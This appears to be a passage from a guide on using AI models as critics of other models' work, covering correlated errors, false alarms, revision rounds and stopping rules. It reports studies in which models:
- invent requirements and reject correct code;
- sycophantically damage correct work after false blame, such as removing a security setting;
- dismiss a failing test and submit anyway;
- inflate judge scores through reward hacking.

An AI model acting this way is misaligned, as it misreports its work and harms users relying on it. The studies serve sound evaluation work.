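On the second program, the mixed pair missed fewer faults than it would have if the two reviewers' misses were independent (covariance −0.038). One fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code readers, and another by 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers. On the first program the covariance was slightly positive, yet the mixed pair still beat two reviews of the same kind. The results for pairs are calculated from each group's miss rates, since no one actually combined two people's reviews, and sixteen faults is a very small sample.

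Mixing critics also has a general mathematical justification. If critics A and B miss a given fault with probabilities a and b, and reviews are independent for any given fault, then one review from each will both miss it with probability ab. The probability is a² for two reviews by A and b² for two by B. Since (a − b)² can't be negative, ab is never more than the average of a² and b². On average, a mixed pair therefore misses no more faults than the mean of the numbers missed by two reviews from A and two from B. If A is much better than B, however, two reviews by A may still miss fewer faults than one of each.

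In the railway experiment, both the people and the methods differed. An AI critic might do the equivalent by running a program as well as reading it, or by opening the cited papers as well as judging them from memory. In a small security audit, Song compared changing the instructions with changing the model. Three models reviewed two software libraries from the viewpoints of an attacker, a defender and an architect. On average, 23% of the combined findings overlapped when the same model changed viewpoint, and 15% overlapped when a different model took the same viewpoint. This slightly favours changing the model, but nobody checked which findings were real, and two critics that each invent faults will also overlap very little.

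### How similar language models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, where random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

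This measure is more useful for assessing a generator and its critic than for assessing two critics. A critic that would have made the generator's mistake itself is likely to approve the answer, whereas a critic with a different wrong answer would at least object. For two critics, the relevant measure is how often both miss a fault. The 60% figure doesn't measure that, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.

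More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy was associated with a rise in agreement of about 5.5 percentage points, compared with only 2.2 points for having the same developer. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, because two models that both give the right answer would then appear to share an error. Plausible wrong options could also raise agreement, even between models that work differently.

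Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, took more care over chance agreement. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, simply because both are usually right. Their measure removes this effect:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. A score of zero means no similarity beyond that.

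Nine models then judged whether other models' written answers were correct, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. Judges also favored similar models from other families, so choosing a critic from another developer may not remove the bias.

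Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

### Whether models are converging

If that trend continued, a second model would become less useful as models improved. But both studies date from 2025, and newer evidence is mixed. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word choices, such as a colour or a dance. Across six major developers, newer models tended to give more conventional answers, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and how unusual the answers were. Comparing small and large models separately shrank the correlation to −0.12, which could easily be chance.

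Preferring the same colour is very different from missing the same fault. But the census does show that a developer can change a model so much after its initial training that two models from one family behave quite differently. One version of DeepSeek's V3 gave fairly conventional answers, while the later V3.2 was among the most unusual of all the models.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) come closer to measuring joint misses. They gave pairs of models the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. They tested 15 open models from five families and used a simple classifier to read each verdict from the model's internal activations.

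Errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family, at 0.26 against 0.36. But both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of the false claims when they came from different families, and 9.8% when they came from the same one. With another type of classifier, the different-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. This can happen because the covariance in the joint-miss formula accounted for only about half of the joint errors, and the rest came from the product of the two error rates. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

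Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, a user asks both models, in separate prompts, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share an error. Unlike capture-recapture, this test gives a guaranteed minimum number of shared errors without assuming independence. But it can't detect consistent errors, as when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. On three sets of claims, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair agreed on was false, but the test could prove errors in only 2% to 11%.

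### What a panel of models is worth

Some users go further and ask a whole panel of models to vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors, r, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information, where k is the number of judges:

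effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Adding judges with the same correlation, r, can't raise the panel's effective number of independent judges above 1/r, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

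Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. Still, the figures are similar for other tasks. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online products, 21 judges provided about as much information as 2.6 independent ones. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than giving an existing model a new prompt. Unlike Kohli's panel, the *SynthAVE* panel clearly outperformed each of its members.

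The correlation can be much higher. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three developers forecast 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the same formula, the three together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is inevitable in forecasting because everyone tends to miss surprising events, but that applies to people too.

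A vote is a poor way to combine critics, however, because it discards a fault that only one of them notices. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%, and at least one model had the right answer to 98.4%. Critics can instead put all their findings into one list, provided that someone then checks which are real. A second critic can therefore contribute more than the number of effective votes suggests.

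Measuring how differently models write may also help in choosing a more useful pair. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used file compression to compare 38 models' answers to open-ended questions, after allowing for differences in length and in the characters used. Two texts take up less space when compressed together if they share many patterns. Models whose answers had less in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, although the link was modest. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not help predict shared errors once the analysis accounted for the compression measure.

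Groups of five models chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability. The gain is small, and the test used questions with fixed answers. A trial on work with known faults, which helps in choosing a single critic, can also measure the overlap directly by counting the faults that both critics in each pair miss.

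## False alarms, and checking the critic's findings

Combining two critics' findings also combines their false alarms. In Song's experiment, the outside critics returned 771 findings that matched a planted error and 1,988 (about 72% of the total) that didn't. When Claude reviewed its own work, 75% of its findings didn't match. Even allowing for real mistakes that the scoring didn't count, anyone who acted on every finding would have made many needless changes.

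False alarms come partly from the critic's instructions. If its only task is to find faults, wrong findings carry no penalty, and an empty list looks like a failure to do the work. Many possible faults are doubtful, such as a line that fails only on an unusual input the requirement may not allow, and a critic with these instructions will tend to report them. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find bugs, showed a trade-off between catching real bugs and inventing them.

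But models also reject sound work when the question is neutral. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models 114 pairs of circuit designs in the hardware language Verilog, with one correct design and one buggy design in each pair. The models judged each design separately as correct or buggy. In total, they rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs only 59 times. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but false rejection rates across all 12 ranged from 2% to 59%. Some models misapplied the rules of Verilog, and others invented timing or coding-style requirements that weren't in the specification.

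### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that making the critic justify its verdict increased false alarms. They gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one, and used three prompts. The first asked only whether the program met the written requirement. The second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

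With the bare question, GPT-4o rejected 43 of the 164 correct programs in HumanEval, one of the three problem sets. When it also had to explain and fix, it rejected 120, which is 77 more, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from four to none. The average false rejection rate across all models and problem sets rose from 41.9% to 60.7% with the longer prompt.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 false rejections by the reason the model gave. In 48%, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without naming an input that would produce a wrong result. In another 14%, it added a requirement of its own. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

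Asking for the verdict before the explanation, as these prompts did, may be part of the problem. The explanation then comes too late to affect the verdict. Mahmud tried both orders with three models that had been giving short answers. Putting the explanation first raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the models to trace the logic step by step helped only when the explanation came first. With both changes, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct designs. The changes made little difference to models that already reason at length before answering.

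#### Farrag's replication

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, published in November 2026, Farrag repeated Jin and Chen's study with six newer models and added Java versions of some programs. Farrag first checked the answer key and found a serious flaw. The test files in MBPP, the largest of the three problem sets, contained assertions (statements that compare a program's output with the right answer) that never ran. As a result, all 533 supposedly correct programs passed, and so did 252 buggy ones. When Farrag ran the assertions, 26 of the 533 failed and none of the buggy programs passed. The 533 were also copies of only 91 different programs, so one wrong label could count several times.

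Farrag removed the programs whose labels didn't hold up under stronger tests. Among the remaining programs, the share of correct ones that models rejected was 5.4 percentage points higher under the longest prompt than under the bare question (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7). Farrag had decided beforehand that a rise of at least five points would matter in practice. The interval includes five, so the true rise could be above or below that threshold.

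Many of these "false" rejections were right. Farrag examined the supposedly correct programs that models had rejected, tried inputs that had exposed faults in related programs, and found real defects in 79 programs labelled correct. Some of the Java programs, for example, failed when a number grew too large for its variable. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate was 3.7% when models gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. Both figures may be slightly low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected.

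Better models probably explain much of the difference from the original study, although the settings also changed. Bad labels don't explain most of it, because even under the original scoring, the newer models rejected only 20.3% of the correct programs with the longest prompt, compared with 60.7% for the older models. In both studies, the longest prompt multiplied false rejections by roughly 1.4 or 1.5, which adds fewer when a model makes few to begin with.

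The longer prompt didn't catch noticeably more bugs, since the models already rejected 99% of the buggy programs when asked for a bare verdict. But it also gave the user fixes and explanations. When a model correctly rejected a buggy program, its fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time, or 85.1% on the two strictest sets of tests. Other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug. An automatic system that uses only the verdict should therefore ask only for the verdict, while a programmer who has to repair the code may find the fixes and explanations worth the extra false alarms. The fixes need testing before anyone applies them, because 35 of the 121 fixes to programs in which Farrag had found no defect broke the program or didn't run.

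### When faults are rare

A false rejection rate of 3.7% sounds low, but it doesn't tell a user how many of the critic's rejections are right. That also depends on how much of the work is faulty:

share of rejections that are right = buggy programs rejected / all programs rejected.

According to Farrag's corrected figures, a critic asked only for a verdict rejects 99% of buggy programs and 3.7% of correct ones. If 10 of 100 programs are buggy, it rejects about 9.9 buggy programs and 3.3 correct ones, so 75% of its rejections are right. If only one of the 100 is buggy, it rejects about one buggy program and 3.7 correct ones, so only 21% of its rejections are right.

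| Buggy programs in 100 | Prompt | Buggy programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Bare verdict | 9.9 | 3.3 | 75% |
| 10 | Explanation and fix | 9.9 | 5.3 | 65% |
| 1 | Bare verdict | 1.0 | 3.7 | 21% |
| 1 | Explanation and fix | 1.0 | 5.8 | 15% |

The critic is equally good in both cases, but when bugs are rare it has more correct programs to flag by mistake. A useful critic can therefore become a nuisance when the generator improves.

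Security researchers have seen an extreme version of this, because serious flaws in widely used software are rare and AI models can produce plausible reports of them with very little effort. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, the open-source project curl stopped offering rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

### Running the program

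The most direct check on a claimed bug is to run the program. Jin and Chen built a filter that does this whenever a model rejects a program and proposes a fix. It runs the original and the fix on the available tests, and on extra inputs that GPT-4o generates from the requirement. There are four possible outcomes:

- Both versions pass and behave the same. The fix was unnecessary, so the filter accepts the original.
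- The original passes and the fix fails. The filter again accepts the original.
- The original fails and the fix passes. The rejection stands.
- Both fail. The model judges the program again with the failed tests in front of it, up to twice, and the rejection stands if that settles nothing.

The filter cut the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and by more than half on the other two sets. It also let a few more bugs through. For example, the share of buggy HumanEval programs that GPT-4o accepted rose from 0% to 1.8%.

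The filter helped less when Farrag reran it with the MBPP tests working. It reversed 62 of 195 false rejections, lowering the false rejection rate from 12.5% to 8.6%, partly because many of the other rejections were right. In 82 cases the fix and the supposedly correct program gave different outputs on some input, and in 57 of those the requirement supported the fix. Among programs with no known defect, the filter reversed 30 of 58 rejections.

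The filter worked about as well when it used only the examples printed in the requirement, so a user doesn't need a hidden set of tests. But the assertions in the tests have to run. When they were switched off, as in the original release, the filter cleared 19 buggy programs that models had correctly rejected, compared with 11 when they were on.

Allowing the critic to run code doesn't by itself prevent false alarms. Farrag had OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 HumanEval programs with permission to run Python. It caught every bug but rejected 18% of the correct programs. It ran commands in 171 of the reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. Even if the fix works, that doesn't show that the original was broken. The instructions should tell the critic to run the original first.

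### Demanding a failing input

Programmers can also require a critic to name an input on which the program goes wrong. Jin and Chen recommend this, and they also recommend that the critic cite the exact part of the requirement that the program violates. In one of Farrag's examples, Claude Haiku rejected a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, showing that gcd(35, 21) calls gcd(14, 21), which then calls itself with the same arguments forever. A programmer can confirm this in a minute but could need an afternoon to rule out a complaint that "the logic is wrong".

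A failing input is useful only if someone knows the right output. The critic may be mistaken about that output, and the requirement may be wrong too. One MBPP problem asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by a given number. Its example gives 4 as the answer for 5, although 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5.

Some tests avoid the problem because they don't need a right answer for each input. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) describes two. A property test takes a rule that should always hold, such as that encoding and then decoding a message returns the original, and looks for violations using thousands of generated inputs. A differential test compares how an old and a new version of a system behave on the same inputs. It is useful only when the new version is supposed to behave like the old one.

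Many real faults, such as a confusing explanation or a missing warning, can't be shown with a failing input. For these, a critic can at least quote the words it objects to. The documentation for Anthropic's *Code Review*, a commercial tool that reviews programs, suggests a similar rule for claims about how code behaves. The reviewer must cite the file and line that support the claim, and may not infer the behaviour from a name. A citation makes a finding quicker to check, though it doesn't prove the finding is right.

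The person checking should look at the specific fault the critic named, because a critic can reject faulty work for the wrong reason, and anyone who follows its explanation will then repair the wrong thing. In Mahmud's test, 94% of correct rejections cited the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, rejecting 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explaining the bug in only 41% of them.

### A pass that tries to refute each finding

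When no quick test is available, a second pass can try to disprove the finding. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a month-long search for defects, mostly security flaws, that relied on this method. In the first stage, one agent argued that a suspected flaw was real and two argued that it wasn't. To avoid anchoring, the opponents saw the claim but not the reasoning behind it. A suspected flaw survived if neither opponent could refute it from the code and the argument for it was plausible. The survivors then faced more opponents, a practical test and a critic from another model family.

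The process removed about 135 of 171 suspected flaws, or 79%. The first stage alone removed about 63%. The critic from another model family removed only about five more, but those had passed every other check.

Nobody knows how many of the 135 were real, since a pass told to refute findings is biased towards rejecting them. At least one real flaw was nearly lost this way, when the agents unanimously rejected a suspected flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library. It was later revived and became a publicly registered vulnerability. The agents had also accepted the nonexistent OpenSSL flaw, so even a unanimous verdict needs a practical test.

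The checker also needs a narrow job. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, advises using a separate checker that can't file findings of its own. Otherwise it could add false alarms that nobody has checked.

Refutation is harder to rely on in mathematics, where a critic's objection may be as difficult to check as the proof. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in economic theory, treats each finding as a lead for a person to follow up. False alarms there typically come from differences in conventions or demands for more generality than the result needs. The guide also warns that a claim isn't proved just because a critic failed to find a flaw in it.

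### Anthropic's code review

Anthropic combines several of these filters when it reviews changes to Claude Code, as *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) explains. Claude first runs the tests, and a second agent reads the change in a new session. After the programmer submits the change, several agents search it for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks those that pass by severity. A separate pass looks for security problems. Unresolved findings from either review block the change, and a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it.

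In the version Anthropic sells, each searching agent looks for a different kind of problem. Anthropic says a verification step then checks each suspected bug against how the code behaves. Customers can limit the number of minor findings in a review.

Ranking by severity is useful because the findings that models label serious are more often correct. In Song's experiment, about 56% of the findings that Claude labelled critical matched a planted error, compared with 18% of those it labelled minor. For the outside critics, the figures were 37% and 20%. However, the minor findings included 45% of the planted errors that Claude's reviews matched, so putting minor findings at the bottom of the list is safer than deleting them.

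Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the review system's findings as incorrect. After Anthropic introduced the system, the share of its own code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Of the changes over 1,000 lines, 84% produced findings, and the average was 7.5 issues per change. Of those under 50 lines, 31% produced findings, and the average was 0.5. A review took about 20 minutes and usually cost $15 to $25.

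That last figure doesn't establish a false alarm rate below 1%, because an engineer who ignores a wrong finding may not bother to mark it. Cursor, which makes a rival reviewer called Bugbot, uses a stricter measure. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, counts a finding as right only if the programmer had dealt with it by the time the change was merged. The share of findings that met this standard rose from 52% at Bugbot's launch in July 2025 to 78%. This measure probably overstates false alarms, since programmers also leave real but unimportant faults alone. The two companies' figures can't be compared, and each company is describing a product it sells.

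### What votes from one model can do

paddo, the developer who has other models review Claude's work, objects that all of Anthropic's searchers and voters are Claude: "If Claude has a blind spot, five Claudes share it." This is clearly right about missed faults. Agents can vote only on findings that another agent has raised, so a vote can't recover a bug that no agent noticed.

Repeating a check doesn't remove false alarms that come from a consistent misunderstanding. Mahmud had each of three models judge every design five times, with a setting that lets answers vary, and took the majority verdict. All five verdicts were the same in 93–94% of cases, and voting never improved accuracy. A majority vote across three models from different developers did better, but only matched the best single model.

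Votes can still remove false alarms that arise by chance. When Farrag had models judge programs a second time, 28 of 167 false rejections became acceptances. Chance probably matters more in an open-ended review, where the critic also has to choose what to mention.

An early version of Bugbot used such a filter. According to Cursor, it reviewed each change eight times, with the parts of the change in a different order each time, and dropped any bug that only one pass had found. A separate model then checked the remaining bugs. As an invented example, suppose the eight passes are independent and each kind of finding has the following chance of appearing in any one pass.

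| Kind of finding | Chance in one pass | Chance of surviving the vote |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm that arises by chance | 10% | 19% |
| False alarm from a consistent misunderstanding | 90% | almost 100% |
| Real fault that is fairly easy to see | 50% | 96% |
| Real fault that is hard to see | 10% | 19% |

Without the vote, the chance false alarm would appear in at least one of the eight passes 57% of the time. The vote removes about two thirds of those cases, but it removes hard-to-see real faults at the same rate because it can't distinguish them from chance false alarms.

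Anthropic's method can avoid some of that loss. Its voters judge whether a finding is real, so they can confirm a bug that only one agent found. They may still reject a real finding that Claude tends to misunderstand. paddo's setup has this weakness too, because Claude decides which findings to discard.

### Scoring the reviewer

Anthropic also tests the reviewer itself. According to paddo, the team turns every past incident into a test case and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if it raises the score. The team also limits the number of review rounds. paddo admits never scoring the outside reviewers, and so can't say whether Grok adds anything to Codex.

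Real incidents are probably better test cases than artificial bugs. For each of 42 designs, Mahmud tested 12 models on both a real bug written by a language model and an artificial one made by changing a single operation. In 504 checks of each kind, the models missed the real bug 28 times and the artificial one 9 times. Mahmud suggests that a changed symbol stands out, while a bug written by a model is in code that looks right throughout.

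A reviewer that objected to everything would get full marks on a test made up only of incidents. The test also needs sound changes, ideally in the proportion the reviewer will meet in practice, so that false alarms lower the score.

The answer key needs checking as well. Mahmud's first set of 120 pairs included six designs that were labeled buggy but worked. They had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the models appeared to miss.

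## Revising after a critique, and when to stop

If a critic notices that the percentages in the library report add up to 110 and proposes changing the 25% to 15%, the generator can accept that fix. Or it can check the survey data, find that the 62% was wrong, and correct that instead. If the critic complains that the report gives no figure for last year, the generator can rebut the finding by quoting the 51% from the report.

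Some tools let the generator decide which findings to fix. Claude Code has a command, /ship, that submits a code change for review and handles the resulting comments. Osmani (2026) writes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that the command fixes only the findings it judges valid. If the user adds another company's review bot, the command treats that bot's comments as claims to check against the code.

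Language models have difficulty rebutting a critique because they tend to agree with what they are told (sycophancy). A request to "fix the issues" also implies that there are issues, and the easiest way to comply is to change something. If a finding is a false alarm, any change made to address it alters something that was right.

### Correct work, falsely accused

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage this can do. In each of 365 tasks, a model started with correct work that it had either just finished or inherited from an earlier session. It then received a message or file that falsely blamed the work for a later problem. The model could read the reasons for the work, but it couldn't reach the outside systems that held the facts needed to settle the matter. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

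In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting for a fault. No replacement certificate was available, so removing the setting would switch off encrypted connections. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this and removed the setting anyway. Three other models kept it and asked for the certificate provider to check.

Across 14 models, the share of runs that damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60% for MiniMax M2.7. Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and acted on it. Stronger models damaged less work, but when they did, they had often already cited the evidence supporting it. This happened in 59% of Claude Opus 5's damaging runs. Models were less likely to defend work with evidence when they had just finished and checked it themselves, although the average damage was about the same.

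Mao and colleagues told two of the models not to undo verified work without new evidence that they could check, and the share of runs with damage fell from 42% to 13%. A software gate that blocked destructive commands until the model cited such evidence, or the user confirmed again, lowered it to 12%.

Every accusation in this test was false, so the results don't show how many justified corrections the instruction would prevent. The accusations were also designed to be impossible to check. A critic's finding about a program is usually easier to check, so damage should be rarer in ordinary review.

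### When a round helps

A round of review and revision improves the work only if it repairs more faults than it introduces. Let f be the share of the work that is faulty, r the share of those faults that the round repairs, and d the share of the sound work that it damages. The round helps if

r × f > d × (1 − f), which is the same as f > d / (r + d).

The second form shows that a round can do harm even when r is much larger than d, if the work starts with few faults.

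Suppose a report has 100 claims, 20 of them wrong. The first round of revision fixes half of the wrong claims but makes 5% of the right ones wrong. The remaining original errors are mostly the hard ones, so the second round fixes only two, while still making about 5% of the right claims wrong.

| | Wrong before | Repaired | Introduced | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
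| Round 2 | 14 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

If the second round had also repaired half of the faults, the number of wrong claims would have fallen to 11. The second round is harmful because the repair rate fell. The final report is still better than the draft, but the version after the first round was the best, and a user who kept only the latest version has lost it.

The count gives every fault the same weight, so a round that corrects three commas and breaks one calculation satisfies the condition, even though few people would want that result.

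*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* supplies real values for programs. The table adds the two self-reviews to the mixed pairings described earlier.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts repaired | Working drafts broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | +21 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | +15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 0 |
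| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | −10 |

GPT-5.5 repaired 30% of Claude's failing drafts and broke 12% of the working ones. At those rates, review would repair more drafts than it broke only if more than 29% were failing, but just 9% were. Claude broke less than 3% of its own working drafts, but that still cancelled out its repairs.

In a sample of revisions the researchers read, the helpful ones tended to keep the draft's design and repair one part of it, while the harmful ones often threw out something that worked. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working median calculation with one that failed. The researchers didn't count how often this happened. Their prompt may have encouraged it, because the reviewer always had to return a complete program and never had to decide first whether the draft needed changing.

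The condition also shows what happens if a user applies every fix a critic proposes. The corrected figures in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* imply that a user who did this with 100 programs, ten of them buggy, would repair about nine and break one or two correct ones. If only one of the 100 were buggy, the user would repair about one and still break one or two, so the round would roughly break even or do harm. Farrag also cites Kim (2026) as evidence that models can break working code when they refine it without running it.

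### Good findings, bad repairs

A model can respond to a valid finding with a bad change, so checking the findings first doesn't remove the danger. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), a blog post by the AI company Imbue, describes an experiment in which one agent wrote a change to a program, a second reviewed it and a third addressed the comments, each in a separate session.

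In one case, Claude Opus correctly fixed how a web browser reads colours. The reviewer reasonably asked for more tests. Claude Sonnet, as the fixer, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. Sonnet noticed the failure, decided its changes hadn't caused it, and submitted the work.

Imbue calls this overreach. To see how common it was, the company ran reviews on 15 changes that already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues with eight, mostly requests for tests, and one of the 15 ended up worse. Over the whole experiment, the average score did not change significantly. Some changes improved, including one that went from passing 22 of 23 tests to passing all 23 with every fixer tried.

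Longer review comments made overreach worse for the weaker model. In one change, the reviewer had pointed out a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code. Given a summary of these comments, Sonnet changed four lines and the code still passed 16 of 17 tests. Given the full comments, with the reviewer's reasoning, it changed 113 lines across eight files and the code passed only 8. On average, Sonnet changed 46 lines with the full comments and 19 with summaries, while Opus changed 11 and 9. It may therefore be best to leave the detailed reasoning out of what a weaker fixer receives, even though it helps a person check a finding. This evidence comes from 64 trials with 16 tasks.

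The fixer's instructions mattered too. The original prompt told it to fix the issues identified. When Imbue told it to act only when confident, or otherwise allowed it to skip difficult issues, Sonnet's worst failures disappeared. The exact phrasing of this permission made little difference.

### What further rounds add

Revision works better when it is based on a test result than on a model's opinion. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) compared Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own draft, with Self-Debug, in which it is given the results of running the program. Both methods started from the same drafts, across seven models and three problem sets. One round of Self-Refine lowered the share of correct programs in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and problem set, by as much as 8.1 percentage points, and raised it in four. One round of Self-Debug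 raised the share in 16, by as much as 9.6 points, and never lowered it.

*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* attributes the losses from Self-Refine to false alarms. Critics reported flaws in working programs, and the writers introduced bugs while trying to fix them. Using a smaller model as the critic made this worse. It also raised the total cost, because the cheaper critic triggered many more rounds.

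Even with real test results, most of the benefit comes early. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* gave three models up to ten attempts to repair each failing program, and 53% of the total improvement came from the first attempt. In 38% of the programs that were never repaired, the model returned the same wrong program ten times. Showing it the full history of its attempts raised this share to 49% and did not help it repair more programs.

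A failing program was 36 times as likely to recover if at least one of the model's other first drafts for the same task had passed. If several fresh drafts all fail, the task is probably beyond the model, and more rounds of revision are unlikely to help.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with the RefineBench benchmark. When models had to improve their answers without help, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8% over several rounds and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1%. With targeted feedback, the leading models produced nearly perfect answers within five turns. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at finding what to change.

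### Fifty rounds overnight

Automatic review can continue long after it stops being useful. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a change to Claude Code that went through more than fifty rounds of review in one night.

A loop like this can keep going because each fix is new code that the critic can find fault with. InfoQ also mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. In a large program, such a reviewer will rarely run out of findings.

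Wang reports that daily changes to Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. People can't watch every loop at that scale, so the process needs a rule for when to stop.

### Choosing a stopping rule

A fixed cap on rounds is the simplest rule. It always ends the loop, requires no judgement from a model and fits the evidence that most of the gain comes early. The /ship command caps time instead, and stops monitoring a change after seven days if nobody has merged or closed it. But a cap ignores the state of the work. Three rounds may be too few for a large program, while in the example of the 100 claims, two rounds were already one too many. Keeping every version makes it possible to return to an earlier one.

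A rule that adapts better to the work is to stop when a round produces no new confirmed findings. The findings have to be confirmed because a critic told to look for faults will usually report some. The critic also needs to stay within the current change, or it will keep finding real faults in old code. But this rule can end the review too early. Most of Song's reviews missed well over half of the planted errors, so one review with no confirmed findings is weak evidence that none remain. The size of the last revision also helps decide whether to repeat the review. A corrected date, for example, doesn't call for another full review under Fagan's five-percent threshold for repeating an inspection.

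Passing tests are a better signal to stop where good tests exist. Software should enforce the rule that tests must pass first, since Imbue's fixer saw a failing test and dismissed it. Passing tests don't rule out faults that the tests don't cover. In more than 70% of Imbue's trials, the score stayed the same after review, but some of the changes made in those trials were still improvements. One stopped a program from repeating its set-up every time someone asked for the version number. A loop that ended as soon as the tests passed would have missed that improvement.

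Waiting for a high enough score from the critic is riskier. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan and colleagues (2024) had a model revise essays using feedback and scores from a judge that ran on the same model. The judge's scores rose from round to round, while human ratings stayed flat or fell. The gap was wider when the writer and the judge saw the same earlier rounds. The models are old, but the result is a good reason to start the critic in a new session each time and not to treat a rising score as proof of progress.

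If the generator rebuts a finding and the critic raises it again without new evidence, another round is unlikely to settle the dispute. It needs a person, who can read both arguments or find a fact that neither model could reach, as in the case of the security certificate. Imbue similarly recommends that people concentrate on the findings the fixer skipped.

This takes up people's time, which Wang treats as the scarce resource in code review. The Claude Code team aims for most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author. It tracks how many human approvals each change needs, how long changes wait for them, and how often it undoes a change or deals with an incident. If reversals or incidents become more common, people are spending the time they saved on review fixing problems.

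## Training a model to be a critic

A prompt can tell a model to look harder for faults, but it doesn't make the model better at recognising them. In Jin and Chen's study, the more demanding prompts mostly produced more false alarms. Developers can instead train a model to recognise faults.

Ordinary training doesn't necessarily teach a model to review. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained to reach the right final answer in mathematics often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and training that checks only the answer doesn't penalise this.

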